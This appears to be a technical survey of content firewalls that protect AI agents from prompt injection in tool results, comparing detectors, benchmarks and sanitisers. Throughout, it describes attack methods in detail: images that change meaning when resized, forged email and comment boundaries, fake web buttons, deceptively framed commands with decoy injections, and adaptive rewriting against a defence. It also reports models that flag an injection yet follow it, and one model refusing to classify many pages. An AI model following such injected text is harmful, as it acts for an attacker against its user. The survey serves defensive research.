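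Services often resize an image before the model reads it, so an attacker can prepare one whose meaning changes when it shrinks. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) treats this resizing as part of the attack. A filter that inspects the full-size original may therefore approve an image that has a different meaning by the time it reaches the model.

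Li proposes a faster remedy for office files, called Prism. It uses the file format's rules, including those for number formats, to work out what text a person would see, and gives the model only that text. It handles most cases in about half a millisecond and renders the document only when the rules aren't enough to determine what a person would see.

Whatever the file type, a firewall should look at the original for signs of concealment and then check the exact text or resized image that the model will receive. If the two versions disagree about an amount or an account number, cleaning can't tell which is right, and the safer course is to hold the item for review. (A web page can also change between the check and the agent's next visit.)

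### Forged boundaries

Cleaners usually use simple rules to handle marks that imitate message boundaries. *enclawed* adds a label before any line that begins with a role name, such as "system" or "user", to show that the line is quoted content. This also labels every line of an ordinary chat transcript, but leaves the words intact. ResumeShield deletes any copy of its own data marks from a CV so that a candidate can't close the data section early. These rules catch exact copies, which would be enough for a database.

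In SQL, a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so one inside a customer's name could end the name early and turn the rest into a command. Escaping prevents this by marking each quotation mark in the name as part of the text. Because the database's parser follows an exact grammar, correct escaping works for every possible name, as do the parameterised queries that David C describes.

Tool results often use a similar format called JSON, in which quotation marks, colons and braces separate one field from another. In an email record, the mail service fills in the sender's address, but the sender can write anything in the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote body text that resembled the end of one email and the start of another, with a forged sender. The email software had escaped the quotation marks correctly, so a JSON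 parser would have parsed the record as one email, but the models often interpreted it as two.

A model interprets the whole sequence of tokens by what it resembles, with no separate parser to enforce the grammar, so a close imitation of a boundary can work as well as a real one. In tests on GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with typographic ones and 38.8% with an unrelated symbol in their place. The overall structure mattered more than the exact punctuation. Across six models, a complete fake record succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of attempts, compared with 11.8–20.0% for loose fields that didn't form a record. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's role from its style.

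Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. The agent still does what the user asked, but with forged data. In one demonstration, a user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. An attacker posts a comment that looks like two comments, the second of which appears to be from the maintainer and contains a harmful command. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. They asked the user to approve the command, but their explanation wrongly attributed it to the maintainer.

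Browser agents have a similar weakness. They often number the buttons on a page so the model can choose one. An attacker can write a product review that includes a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. Choi and colleagues got this to work on three browser agents. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labels buttons with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

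Many characters can pass for a boundary, so a sanitiser has to remove a wide range of them. Choi and colleagues tested one that stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from every field an outsider could write to. They also tested random codes, which they attached to field names in JSON and used in place of button numbers on web pages. The table shows the range of results across six models. "Correct answers" refers to questions about the data that the model answered correctly when there was no attack.

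| Defence | Attack success, JSON | Correct answers, JSON | Attack success, web pages | Correct answers, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Stripping characters | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |
| Random codes the attacker has not guessed | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |

Stripping stopped most attacks, but it damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text that the models needed to answer the questions. That damage is hard to accept for an agent that has to open the link in an email or edit the file named in a bug report.

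Random codes did much less damage. On web pages, they work only while they stay secret, and attacks succeeded 60–100% of the time when the attacker guessed the right code. In JSON, the attack success rate stayed at 0–3.0% even after a correct guess. Random codes can't protect plain text, which has no field names or button numbers to attach them to. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for these attacks, adding random codes to field names reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-5.2 agent only from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a fake item to a list, such as an extra bank transaction, and the agent included it in the total without checking its code.

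With no added defence, the same agent followed only 0.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary injected commands. Training a model to ignore commands from untrusted sources evidently does little to help it recognise data that comes from them.

### Limiting length

The last step is to truncate very long results, which cost more to process and can exceed what a model or detector can read at once. This should come after the other steps because hidden text and invisible characters would otherwise count towards the length limit.

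A length limit can remove something important, such as the cancellation terms at the end of a contract. An attacker can also pad a page so that a genuine warning falls beyond the cut. The firewall should therefore tell the model that text is missing and let the agent request the next part, which then goes through the same checks. If a firewall checks only the beginning of a document but passes on all of it, an attacker can simply put a command in the unchecked part.

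## Detectors that pass or block content

Format cleaning does not remove commands in the visible text, so a firewall also needs a detector that evaluates the wording. The detector gives each tool result a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to contain injected text. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the firewall blocks the result. Otherwise, it passes the whole result to the model.

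### Pattern lists

The simplest detector is a list of phrases and regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match variations of a phrase. A single match flags the text. Shire and Kim (2026) wrote such a list as a baseline in *PIDS-Bench*. It covered orders to override instructions, requests for the system prompt, invitations to adopt a role, and signs of encoding.

On their main test of 3,918 prompts, everything the list flagged was an attack, but it flagged only 3.5% of the attacks. It also flagged 23% of a separate set of harmless prompts, most of them about security or AI. It would do much better on the repetitive texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web, but they found those texts by searching for known phrases. A pattern list is a simple way to stop copies of a known attack, but it does little against new wording.

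### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Several of the best known start from DeBERTa, a family of small language models that developers can train to label a passage rather than write a reply. These classifiers include Prompt Guard 2 from Meta, a model from the security company ProtectAI, and PIGuard, an academic detector.

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and both are fast enough to check every tool result. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger one takes 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one takes 19.

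Meta designed the first Prompt Guard to detect any attempt to redirect a model. It produced too many false positives because it had no information about what the user had asked for. Meta narrowed the second version to explicit techniques, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions and imitation system markers. When Chennabasappa and colleagues set each detector to flag 1% of harmless English prompts in a private test, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger model in the second version caught 97.5%.

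The narrower scope means that Prompt Guard 2 misses some attacks. In Shire and Kim's test, which also includes role-play, false context and requests for protected data, it caught only 37% of attacks at its default threshold, compared with 86% for ProtectAI's model. Meta did not design it to find some of these attacks.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also applied the larger version to recorded AgentDojo runs by ten models. It would have cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. However, the recordings contained only one type of static attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against a wider range of attacks.

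### Large models as judges

A developer can also give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask it whether a tool result breaks the policy. The model can consider the surrounding text and explain its verdict, but it is slower and costs more. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) add in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that the model may itself be vulnerable, since it has to read the attacker's text.

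One method, known-answer detection, makes use of models' vulnerability to injected instructions. The firewall gives a second model the tool result along with an instruction whose correct answer is known in advance. If the model doesn't return that answer, it has probably followed an instruction in the tool result instead.

Zhong and colleagues' own detector, Rennervate, uses the attention of the agent's model instead of consulting another model. Attention measures how strongly each token of the answer draws on each token of the input. Rennervate uses it to score every token in the tool result, averages neighbouring scores, and raises an alarm when a long enough run of tokens looks suspicious. This also locates the injected text, so a sanitiser can remove it. The method requires access to the model's internals.

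### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. On Meta's English test, the first Prompt Guard caught less than a quarter as many attacks as the larger second version when each could flag only 1% of harmless prompts, even though its AUC was slightly higher (0.987 against 0.980). A few harmless prompts with very high scores barely change the AUC, but to let them through, the operator has to raise the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

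Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on a set of practice examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. An operator who cares more about disruption to users can instead decide how much to accept and set the threshold to match. When Chennabasappa and colleagues compared detectors on AgentDojo, they set each threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's utility by 3%.

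The best threshold can vary widely between training runs. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 itself barely changed, because the detector scored most items near 0 or 1. In one run on the difficult harmless prompts, 63% scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so adjusting the threshold would do little to correct the errors in that 32%.

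### Splitting long documents

Many small classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, and a web page can be many times longer. The usual solution is to slide a window along the page, score each stretch, and give the page the highest score found. The windows overlap so that a command cut in two by one window will probably appear whole in the next. Using the highest score instead of the average prevents an attacker from diluting a command with harmless text around it.

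Each extra window a detector checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless window in 1,000 and errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless pages that are 50 windows long. Developers should therefore set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for whole pages. Splitting a page into windows can also separate a quoted command from the sentence that introduces it as an example, which makes a security tutorial look more like an attack.

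### Harmless text that looks like an attack

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) use the term "over-defence" for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks. When they gave ProtectAI's model a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code, the model put most of its weight on the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

Li and Liu built a test of this called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, manually checked the words most typical of attacks, and had a model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of the words they kept. The table shows how several detectors did in 2024, including Li and Liu's own, which they later renamed PIGuard.

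| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PIGuard performed almost as well as GPT-4o and took about 15 milliseconds per item, compared with nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o. To build it, Li and Liu first trained an ordinary classifier, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had a model write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. This raised the share of NotInject sentences passed from 64% to 87%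 without reducing the share of attacks caught.

Newer models do better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, the worst affected of the safety classifiers it discusses, flagged 1.8% of harmless sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. These figures cover only harmless text, so they don't measure how many injections the classifiers would catch.

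NotInject's sentences are short and artificial, and detectors that handle them can still fail on text that people wrote for other purposes. *CAPTURE* (2025) places harmless sentences containing trigger words in longer material from six subject areas. Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions or AI behaviour from public collections. Their DeBERTa detector had an F1 above 0.98 on the main test and flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts there, but it flagged 31% of the 872.

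None of Shire and Kim's three trained detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on examples Shire and Kim had written themselves, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the 31% figure is not an estimate for everyday traffic. It may be closer to what a security team would see if its agent read vulnerability reports all day.

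Unfamiliar formats also cause more false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from their difficult set and wrapped them in JSON, padded them with other text, or put a line resembling a system prompt in front. ProtectAI's model flagged 45% of the altered prompts, compared with 22% of the difficult set as a whole. This matters for a content firewall because tools commonly return JSON. Subject matter also affects accuracy. Another of their detectors caught only 44% of attacks written in the vocabulary of programming, although it caught nearly all those written for medicine, law or finance.

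A false alarm can end an agent's task. Ma and colleagues tested three of these detectors with a GPT-4o-mini agent. The table gives benign utility, then the attack success rate for static attacks.

| Detector | GitHub | Shopping | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% / 41.1% | 35% / 28.9% | 40% / 80.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 55% / 44.4% | 40% / 20.0% | 30% / 70.5% |
| PIGuard | 30% / 0% | 40% / 0% | 5% / 18.5% |
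| ProtectAI | 5% / 8.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 15.0% |

ProtectAI's model stopped most attacks but also prevented almost all useful work. Prompt Guard interfered little with useful work and gave little protection. PIGuard did very well on shopping, but with it the agent completed almost no daily-life tasks, despite PIGuard's good NotInject score. One likely reason is that the benchmark includes action-open tasks, where the user wants the agent to carry out instructions found in the content. A detector that doesn't know the user's task can't tell those instructions from an attack.

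### BrowseSafe++

If a test takes its attacks from one place and its harmless text from another, a detector can score well by learning differences in topic or style. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. The injections came from live websites in 32,187 pairs and from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, in the other 6,488.

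The researchers, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They took pages that the agent's existing detector had flagged and a sample of pages that matched 25 search patterns, and had about 1.09 million pages after removing duplicates. Three large models each voted twice on whether a page contained a working injection, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes.

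To protect privacy, another model replaced names, addresses and other identifying details on each page but kept the injection word for word. The researchers then produced each page in four formats: HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), an accessibility tree (the structured outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. They kept only the pairs in which the injection survived in all four formats.

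This collection is much closer to real attacks than a set of invented examples, but the way it was gathered biases it. An attack that both the existing detector and the search patterns missed could not enter it, and a false account number with no command around it would probably have failed the vote. About 96% of the injections are explicit in style. The clean pages are not typical web pages, since each is a version of a page that had contained an injection or appeared to.

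### Training a detector on pairs

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs to train a detector called BrowseSafe-Guard and kept 9,175 for testing. The text version has 0.8 billion parameters, small for a language model but about nine times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2. Training minimises this quantity for each pair:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the detector's raw score, which can be any real number. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. The first part of the formula trains the detector to label each page correctly when it sees pages individually, as it must in use.

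The last term penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than the clean one by a comfortable margin. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is close to zero when z is well below zero and grows steadily when z is positive. Chen and colleagues set the margin m to 0.5 and the weight λ to 0.75.

Suppose a clean page full of legitimate instructions scores 1.8 and its attacked copy scores 2.0. The gap is 0.2, so the softplus term is ln(1 + e^0.3), or about 0.85. If training widens the gap to 3, the term falls to about 0.08. Content that the two pages share, such as button labels and help text, adds equally to both scores, so it doesn't change the gap. The detector can reduce the term only by responding to the injection or to something that comes with it.

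In use, the detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest score. Chen and colleagues used part of the training data to set a separate threshold for each text format.

### Detection results

BrowseSafe-Guard was compared with 16 other models, nearly all of them general-purpose models given a written detection policy. Each cell gives the F1 score (0 to 100), followed by the false-positive rate.

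| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35% | 93.26 / 7.40% | 92.98 / 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32% | 91.30 / 15.10% | 91.55 / 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 / 20.99% | 88.96 / 21.21% | 89.67 / 19.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 / 22.71% | 90.07 / 19.18% | 90.74 / 17.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 / 25.32% | 89.54 / 20.98% | 87.44 / 27.64% |
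| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03% | 84.89 / 3.77% | 84.44 / 4.84% |

Astra had the best F1 score of the general-purpose models, but on HTML it flagged about one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 had far fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. Its figures imply that it caught roughly 80% of the attacked HTML pages, compared with about 97% for Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. A firewall that uses a model as a judge therefore needs a rule for refusals. Treating each refusal as an alarm raised Fable's false-positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%.

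The small detector won easily, and it cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $18.95 or more for the frontier models. But Chen and colleagues built both the detector and the test. They trained the detector on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test pages, made by the same process, while the general-purpose models had only a prompt. The detector might also have learned traces of that process, because every injection kept its original wording while a model had rewritten parts of the page around it. A fair estimate of its performance elsewhere requires pages that someone else collected.

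### The same attack in different page formats

BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate was more than five times as high on Markdown as on HTML. An operator can reduce it by raising the threshold. At a higher threshold that Chen and colleagues also tested, the detector flagged 0.88% of clean Markdown pages, but its F1 fell to 90.58, which means it caught about 84% of attacks instead of 94%. On HTML, the higher threshold barely reduced detection.

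The effect also depends on the type of attack. Moving to Markdown reduced the detection rate by only 4 percentage points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for attacks that assign the model a new role, tempt it with a tool or try to override its preferences. The full injection was present in every format, so lost text can't explain these drops.

Checking content in several text formats catches more attacks than checking it in one. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of three formats counted. Using all three triples the number of checks, and a false alarm in any format would also count.

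Most models scored lower on screenshots than on text. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78.43 on its best text format to 37.53 on screenshots, although a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images reached 93.32 with a false-positive rate of 6.08%. A detector's score on HTML is therefore a poor guide to how well it would protect an agent that works from screenshots.

### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

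Chen and colleagues ran 15 of the models through two tests on the same attacked pages. In the detection test, the model classified the page. In the other, it acted as an agent and carried out a user's task on that page. Across all the models, the agent followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 15.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Following was defined broadly and included any step towards the attacker's instruction, even an attempted tool call that never ran. The task prompt also told the agent to finish the job without stopping for confirmation, which probably made it more likely to follow the injection.

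This result suggests that a separate check is worthwhile even when the judge is the same model as the agent. A model working on a task can miss an attack that it would detect if asked directly. However, many of these models also flagged a large share of the clean pages, so the result doesn't show that a check would prevent three-quarters of successful attacks without also blocking many harmless pages.

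### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Half the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test contain an attack, but in ordinary use almost none do. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 HTML pages, of which 100 contain an injection. BrowseSafe-Guard's test results imply that it would catch about 98 of these. It would also flag 1.35% of the 99,900 harmless pages, which is about 1,350. Only about 98 of its roughly 1,450 alarms, or 7%, would be for pages that contain an injection.

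If p is the share of pages with an attack, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)). With one attack per 1,000 pages, f would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. At Astra's false-positive rate of 14.32%, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

Real attacks may be rarer still. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injected text on about eight pages in a million, and at that rate only about one BrowseSafe-Guard alarm in 1,700 would be correct. Their figure is a lower bound, and an agent that reads emails from strangers may meet attacks more often. The 1.35% false-alarm rate also comes from unusually suspicious pages, so it could be lower on a random sample of the web.

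How often a false alarm interrupts a task matters more to a user. If errors are independent, BrowseSafe-Guard would process 20 harmless HTML pages without a false alarm about 76% of the time (0.9865²⁰), compared with about 44% for Opus 5.5 and 5% for Astra. Errors are probably not fully independent, because pages from one site resemble each other, so some users would see false alarms much more often than others.

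Chen and colleagues measured the cost in a working agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which read pages as Markdown. When BrowseSafe-Guard flagged a page, the agent received a notice in its place and carried on. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and benign utility fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, which reduced the attack success rate from 4.0% to 1.4%. (Attackers who revised their text did far better.)

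The detector therefore prevented more tasks on clean pages than attacks on poisoned ones, and clean pages are much more common. Using it could still be worthwhile for an agent that can move money, where one successful attack may do more damage than hundreds of failed tasks. It is harder to justify for an agent that only summarises the news. An operator can also apply a strict threshold only when the agent has access to something valuable.

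Zhong and colleagues point out that if a firewall blocks the whole result, the agent can't finish its task, so even a correctly detected injection becomes a denial of service. An attacker could exploit this, for example by posting an obvious injection in the reviews of a competitor's product so that shopping agents never see the page.

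## Models that rewrite tool results to remove injected text

A sanitiser tries to remove the attacker's command from a bill and pass on the rest, rather than blocking the whole bill, so that the agent can still finish the task. When the command is in visible text, the sanitiser has to identify which words are the attacker's, and most proposals use a second language model to do this.

### A firewall on each side of the tool

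Bhagwatkar and colleagues put one model in front of the tool and another behind it. They call the first the Minimizer and the second the Sanitizer. Both are general-purpose models with a written prompt and no special training. When the banking agent opens the bill, the two work like this:

1. The agent produces a call to read the file.
2. The Minimizer receives the user's task, a description of the tool and the arguments of the call. It returns the arguments that the tool needs, with a short explanation. Here the only argument is the file name, so nothing changes. If the agent had put the user's home address into a payment reference, the Minimizer should take it out.
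3. The runtime executes the trimmed call.
4. The Sanitizer receives the user's task and the text of the bill. Its prompt tells it to remove any injection that asks for something unrelated to the task, to leave personal information alone and to keep the original format. It returns an explanation, a label marking the original as safe or unsafe, and a complete new copy of the text.
5. The runtime passes only the new copy to the agent.

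The Minimizer doesn't keep hostile text away from the agent. It limits what the agent can give away after reading it.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in the March 2026 version of the paper.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
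| Both | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer did better alone than with the Minimizer, which often removed or changed arguments that the tool needed. In one test, the agent requested the prices of four named hotels, and the Minimizer replaced the names with the Ritz, the Savoy and two other famous hotels. In another, it replaced four real hotel names with "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel".

The Sanitizer also made the agent less useful, lowering its benign utility by either 9 or 15 percentage points. The main comparison gives a benign utility of 74.09% with the Sanitizer, but a breakdown of the same benchmark by setting gives 67.68%. The largest drop was in the Slack tasks, from 92% to 60%.

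Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks where utility fell in at least two of three runs, and attribute the drop to the agent's own mistakes in seven and to the Sanitizer's deletions in two. But random variation in the agent's mistakes should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, so a loss of this size suggests that rewriting also makes tasks harder in less obvious ways.

The apparent gain in utility under attack needs a similar correction. Against one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, the Sanitizer raised utility from 61% to 68% on the original benchmark. On the researchers' repaired version, utility was 72% without the Sanitizer and 73% with it.

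Newer agents gain less from a sanitiser, since the GPT-5.2 agent that Choi and colleagues tested already ignored nearly all of AgentDojo's ordinary injected commands. For an agent like that, any loss of benign utility is harder to justify, and the case for a sanitiser depends on whether it stops stronger attacks than AgentDojo's.

### Time and tokens

The Sanitizer adds a model call for every tool result, and the model has to write out the whole result again. This more than tripled the time GPT-4o took to complete the AgentDojo tasks, from 511 to 1,697 seconds with no attack and from 5,918 to 20,811 seconds under attack.

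Bhagwatkar and colleagues also compared the Sanitizer with CaMeL, a defence that runs the agent's plan in a restricted Python interpreter and applies security policies to it. On the attacked banking and Slack tasks, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds and the Sanitizer took 3,348.

Median output tokens per task rose from 271 to 723, which matters for cost because providers usually charge more for output than for input. The reported median for input tokens fell from 2,004 to 1,030. This is surprising, since the Sanitizer has to read each result in addition to the agent, and the lower figure may leave out some of what the agent itself read.

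### What the benchmarks counted as an attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tables show that some attacks still succeeded on two of the four public benchmarks for which they claim "perfect security". In Agent Security Bench, where an agent plans a task in stages and picks tools for each stage, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 68.75% to 16.33%. In InjecAgent, which presents an agent with a single poisoned tool result, the rate fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. The rate reached zero on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers added attempts to steal data.

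The 16.33% is a poor measure of the Sanitizer, because Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's plan even when the agent has not chosen them, then counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. For example, an agent planned to answer an investment question with a market-data tool and a portfolio tool, and the benchmark added a loan-fraud tool to both stages of its plan. Many of the added tools also return harmless-looking text, so a sanitiser has nothing to remove. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25% without a defence, and to 2.58% with the Sanitizer.

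The benchmark also measures useful work poorly. Its tools return fixed responses regardless of the arguments they receive, and an agent gets full marks if it calls the right tools in any order. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% by calling every tool at every stage.

InjecAgent doesn't measure useful work, so a defence that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using both benchmarks and use AgentDojo only in its repaired form.

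### PromptArmor: deleting without rewriting

A sanitiser can also cut pieces out of the original text and leave the rest unchanged. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model to check whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected words. Ordinary code then finds those words in the original and deletes them.

The model's copy of the injected text often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so an exact search would fail. PromptArmor instead searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. If the model leaves out a word, the search still works, but the omitted word may stay in the document. If the model changes a word, the search finds nothing and the whole injection stays. If the first few words also occur earlier in the document, the match could start there and remove legitimate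 text.

Shi and colleagues tested four models in this role, protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4.1. They ran four static attacks for each attacker goal and counted the goal as achieved if any attack worked.

| Model that looks for injections | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% |
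| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% |

GPT-4.1 followed more than half of the attacks when it acted as the agent, but missed almost none when asked to look for them. With BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues also found that models often followed injections they could flag.

Accuracy depends on the model's size and prompt. GPT-3.5 had not learned what "prompt injection" meant, and it missed 60% of attacks when the prompt did not define the term. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 63% of clean results. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way. A firewall that uses a very small general-purpose model to save money may therefore give little protection, although small models trained for the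 task can do much better.

### The three-stage attack

The attacks in these tests have obvious features, such as a standard opening or a block of special tags. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore built a harder test, in which each case moves to the next stage only if the previous one fails:

1. The attacker uses one of AgentDojo's standard attacks.
2. The attacker uses seven kinds of deceptive framing. Some present the command as a routine note or status report, or label it as already verified. Others add a second, obvious injection as a decoy, so that the defence removes the decoy and leaves the real command.
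3. A language model rewrites the attack over ten rounds. It knows which defence it faces, has examples of earlier successes and failures, and gets feedback from the defence after each attempt.

The table shows how many attacks each stage added, as a share of all cases in AgentDojo's Slack setting.

| Defence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
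| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Framing alone defeated PromptArmor in most cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the difference between PromptArmor and the Sanitizer to their designs. PromptArmor passes on everything its model did not identify as an injection, while the Sanitizer rewrites the whole result and has to explain what it removed. This explanation is plausible, but the two defences also have different prompts, so the test does not isolate the cause.

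Shi and colleagues had reported much better results against an attacker who adapts. They ran AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and keeps the ones that work, against agents protected by PromptArmor. The five best templates succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. Both results come from researchers testing their own defence, and the gap between 0.34% and 75.5% shows how much the measured success rate depends on the attacker they choose. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also say they could not fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results, so their version may be weaker than the original.

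The Sanitizer's 0% on AgentDojo and its 30% here are compatible because they measure different things. The 0% is the success rate of one fixed attack text written before the Sanitizer existed. The 30% is the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds at least once in many attempts, using the defence's responses to help.

Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's overall chance of success. After the first two stages, 87.5% of cases remained, and the third stage succeeded in a fifth of those. If the third stage's ten rounds were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have a success rate of about 2.2% (1 − 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). An attacker who can post ten reviews or send ten emails may get that many attempts.

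The 30% may overstate the risk elsewhere, because Slack was the most vulnerable of the four settings. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded in 61% of cases there and 12% in the office workspace. The attacker in the third stage could also see how the defence responded, which the usual threat model rules out because outsiders can normally see only whether an attack worked. Operators can withhold some of this information by keeping the Sanitizer's explanations out of anything outsiders can read.

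### DataFilter: a model trained to copy and cut

A prompted model can roughly recognise an injection without further training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, instead train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to produce the clean copy. They start with 19,000 ordinary examples, each containing an instruction and some data. They keep one copy of each example unchanged and make three attacked versions by inserting an instruction from another example. One version contains only the inserted instruction, one adds an order to ignore what came before, and one puts a fake finished answer before the instruction.

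Training minimises the following quantity:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | u, x)

Here u is the user's instruction, x is the data as it arrives, x_clean is the data without the injection, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The quantity is small when the model gives a high probability to the exact clean text. In examples with no attack, x and x_clean are the same, so the model learns to copy harmless data word for word. The injected instruction is at the start of the data in 20% of attacked examples, at the end in another 20%, and in between in the other 60%.

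Early versions of the model had trouble copying text accurately. After cutting an injection, the model sometimes invented a continuation of the text. To teach it to stop where the data stopped, Wang and colleagues shortened or removed the legitimate data in 35% of the attacked training examples. The model also sometimes repeated its copy endlessly, which they fixed by adding a new marker for the end of the data.

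Rewriting JSON as a single block could also break its format. DataFilter therefore reads the structure with ordinary code, filters each field name and value separately, and puts the pieces back together.

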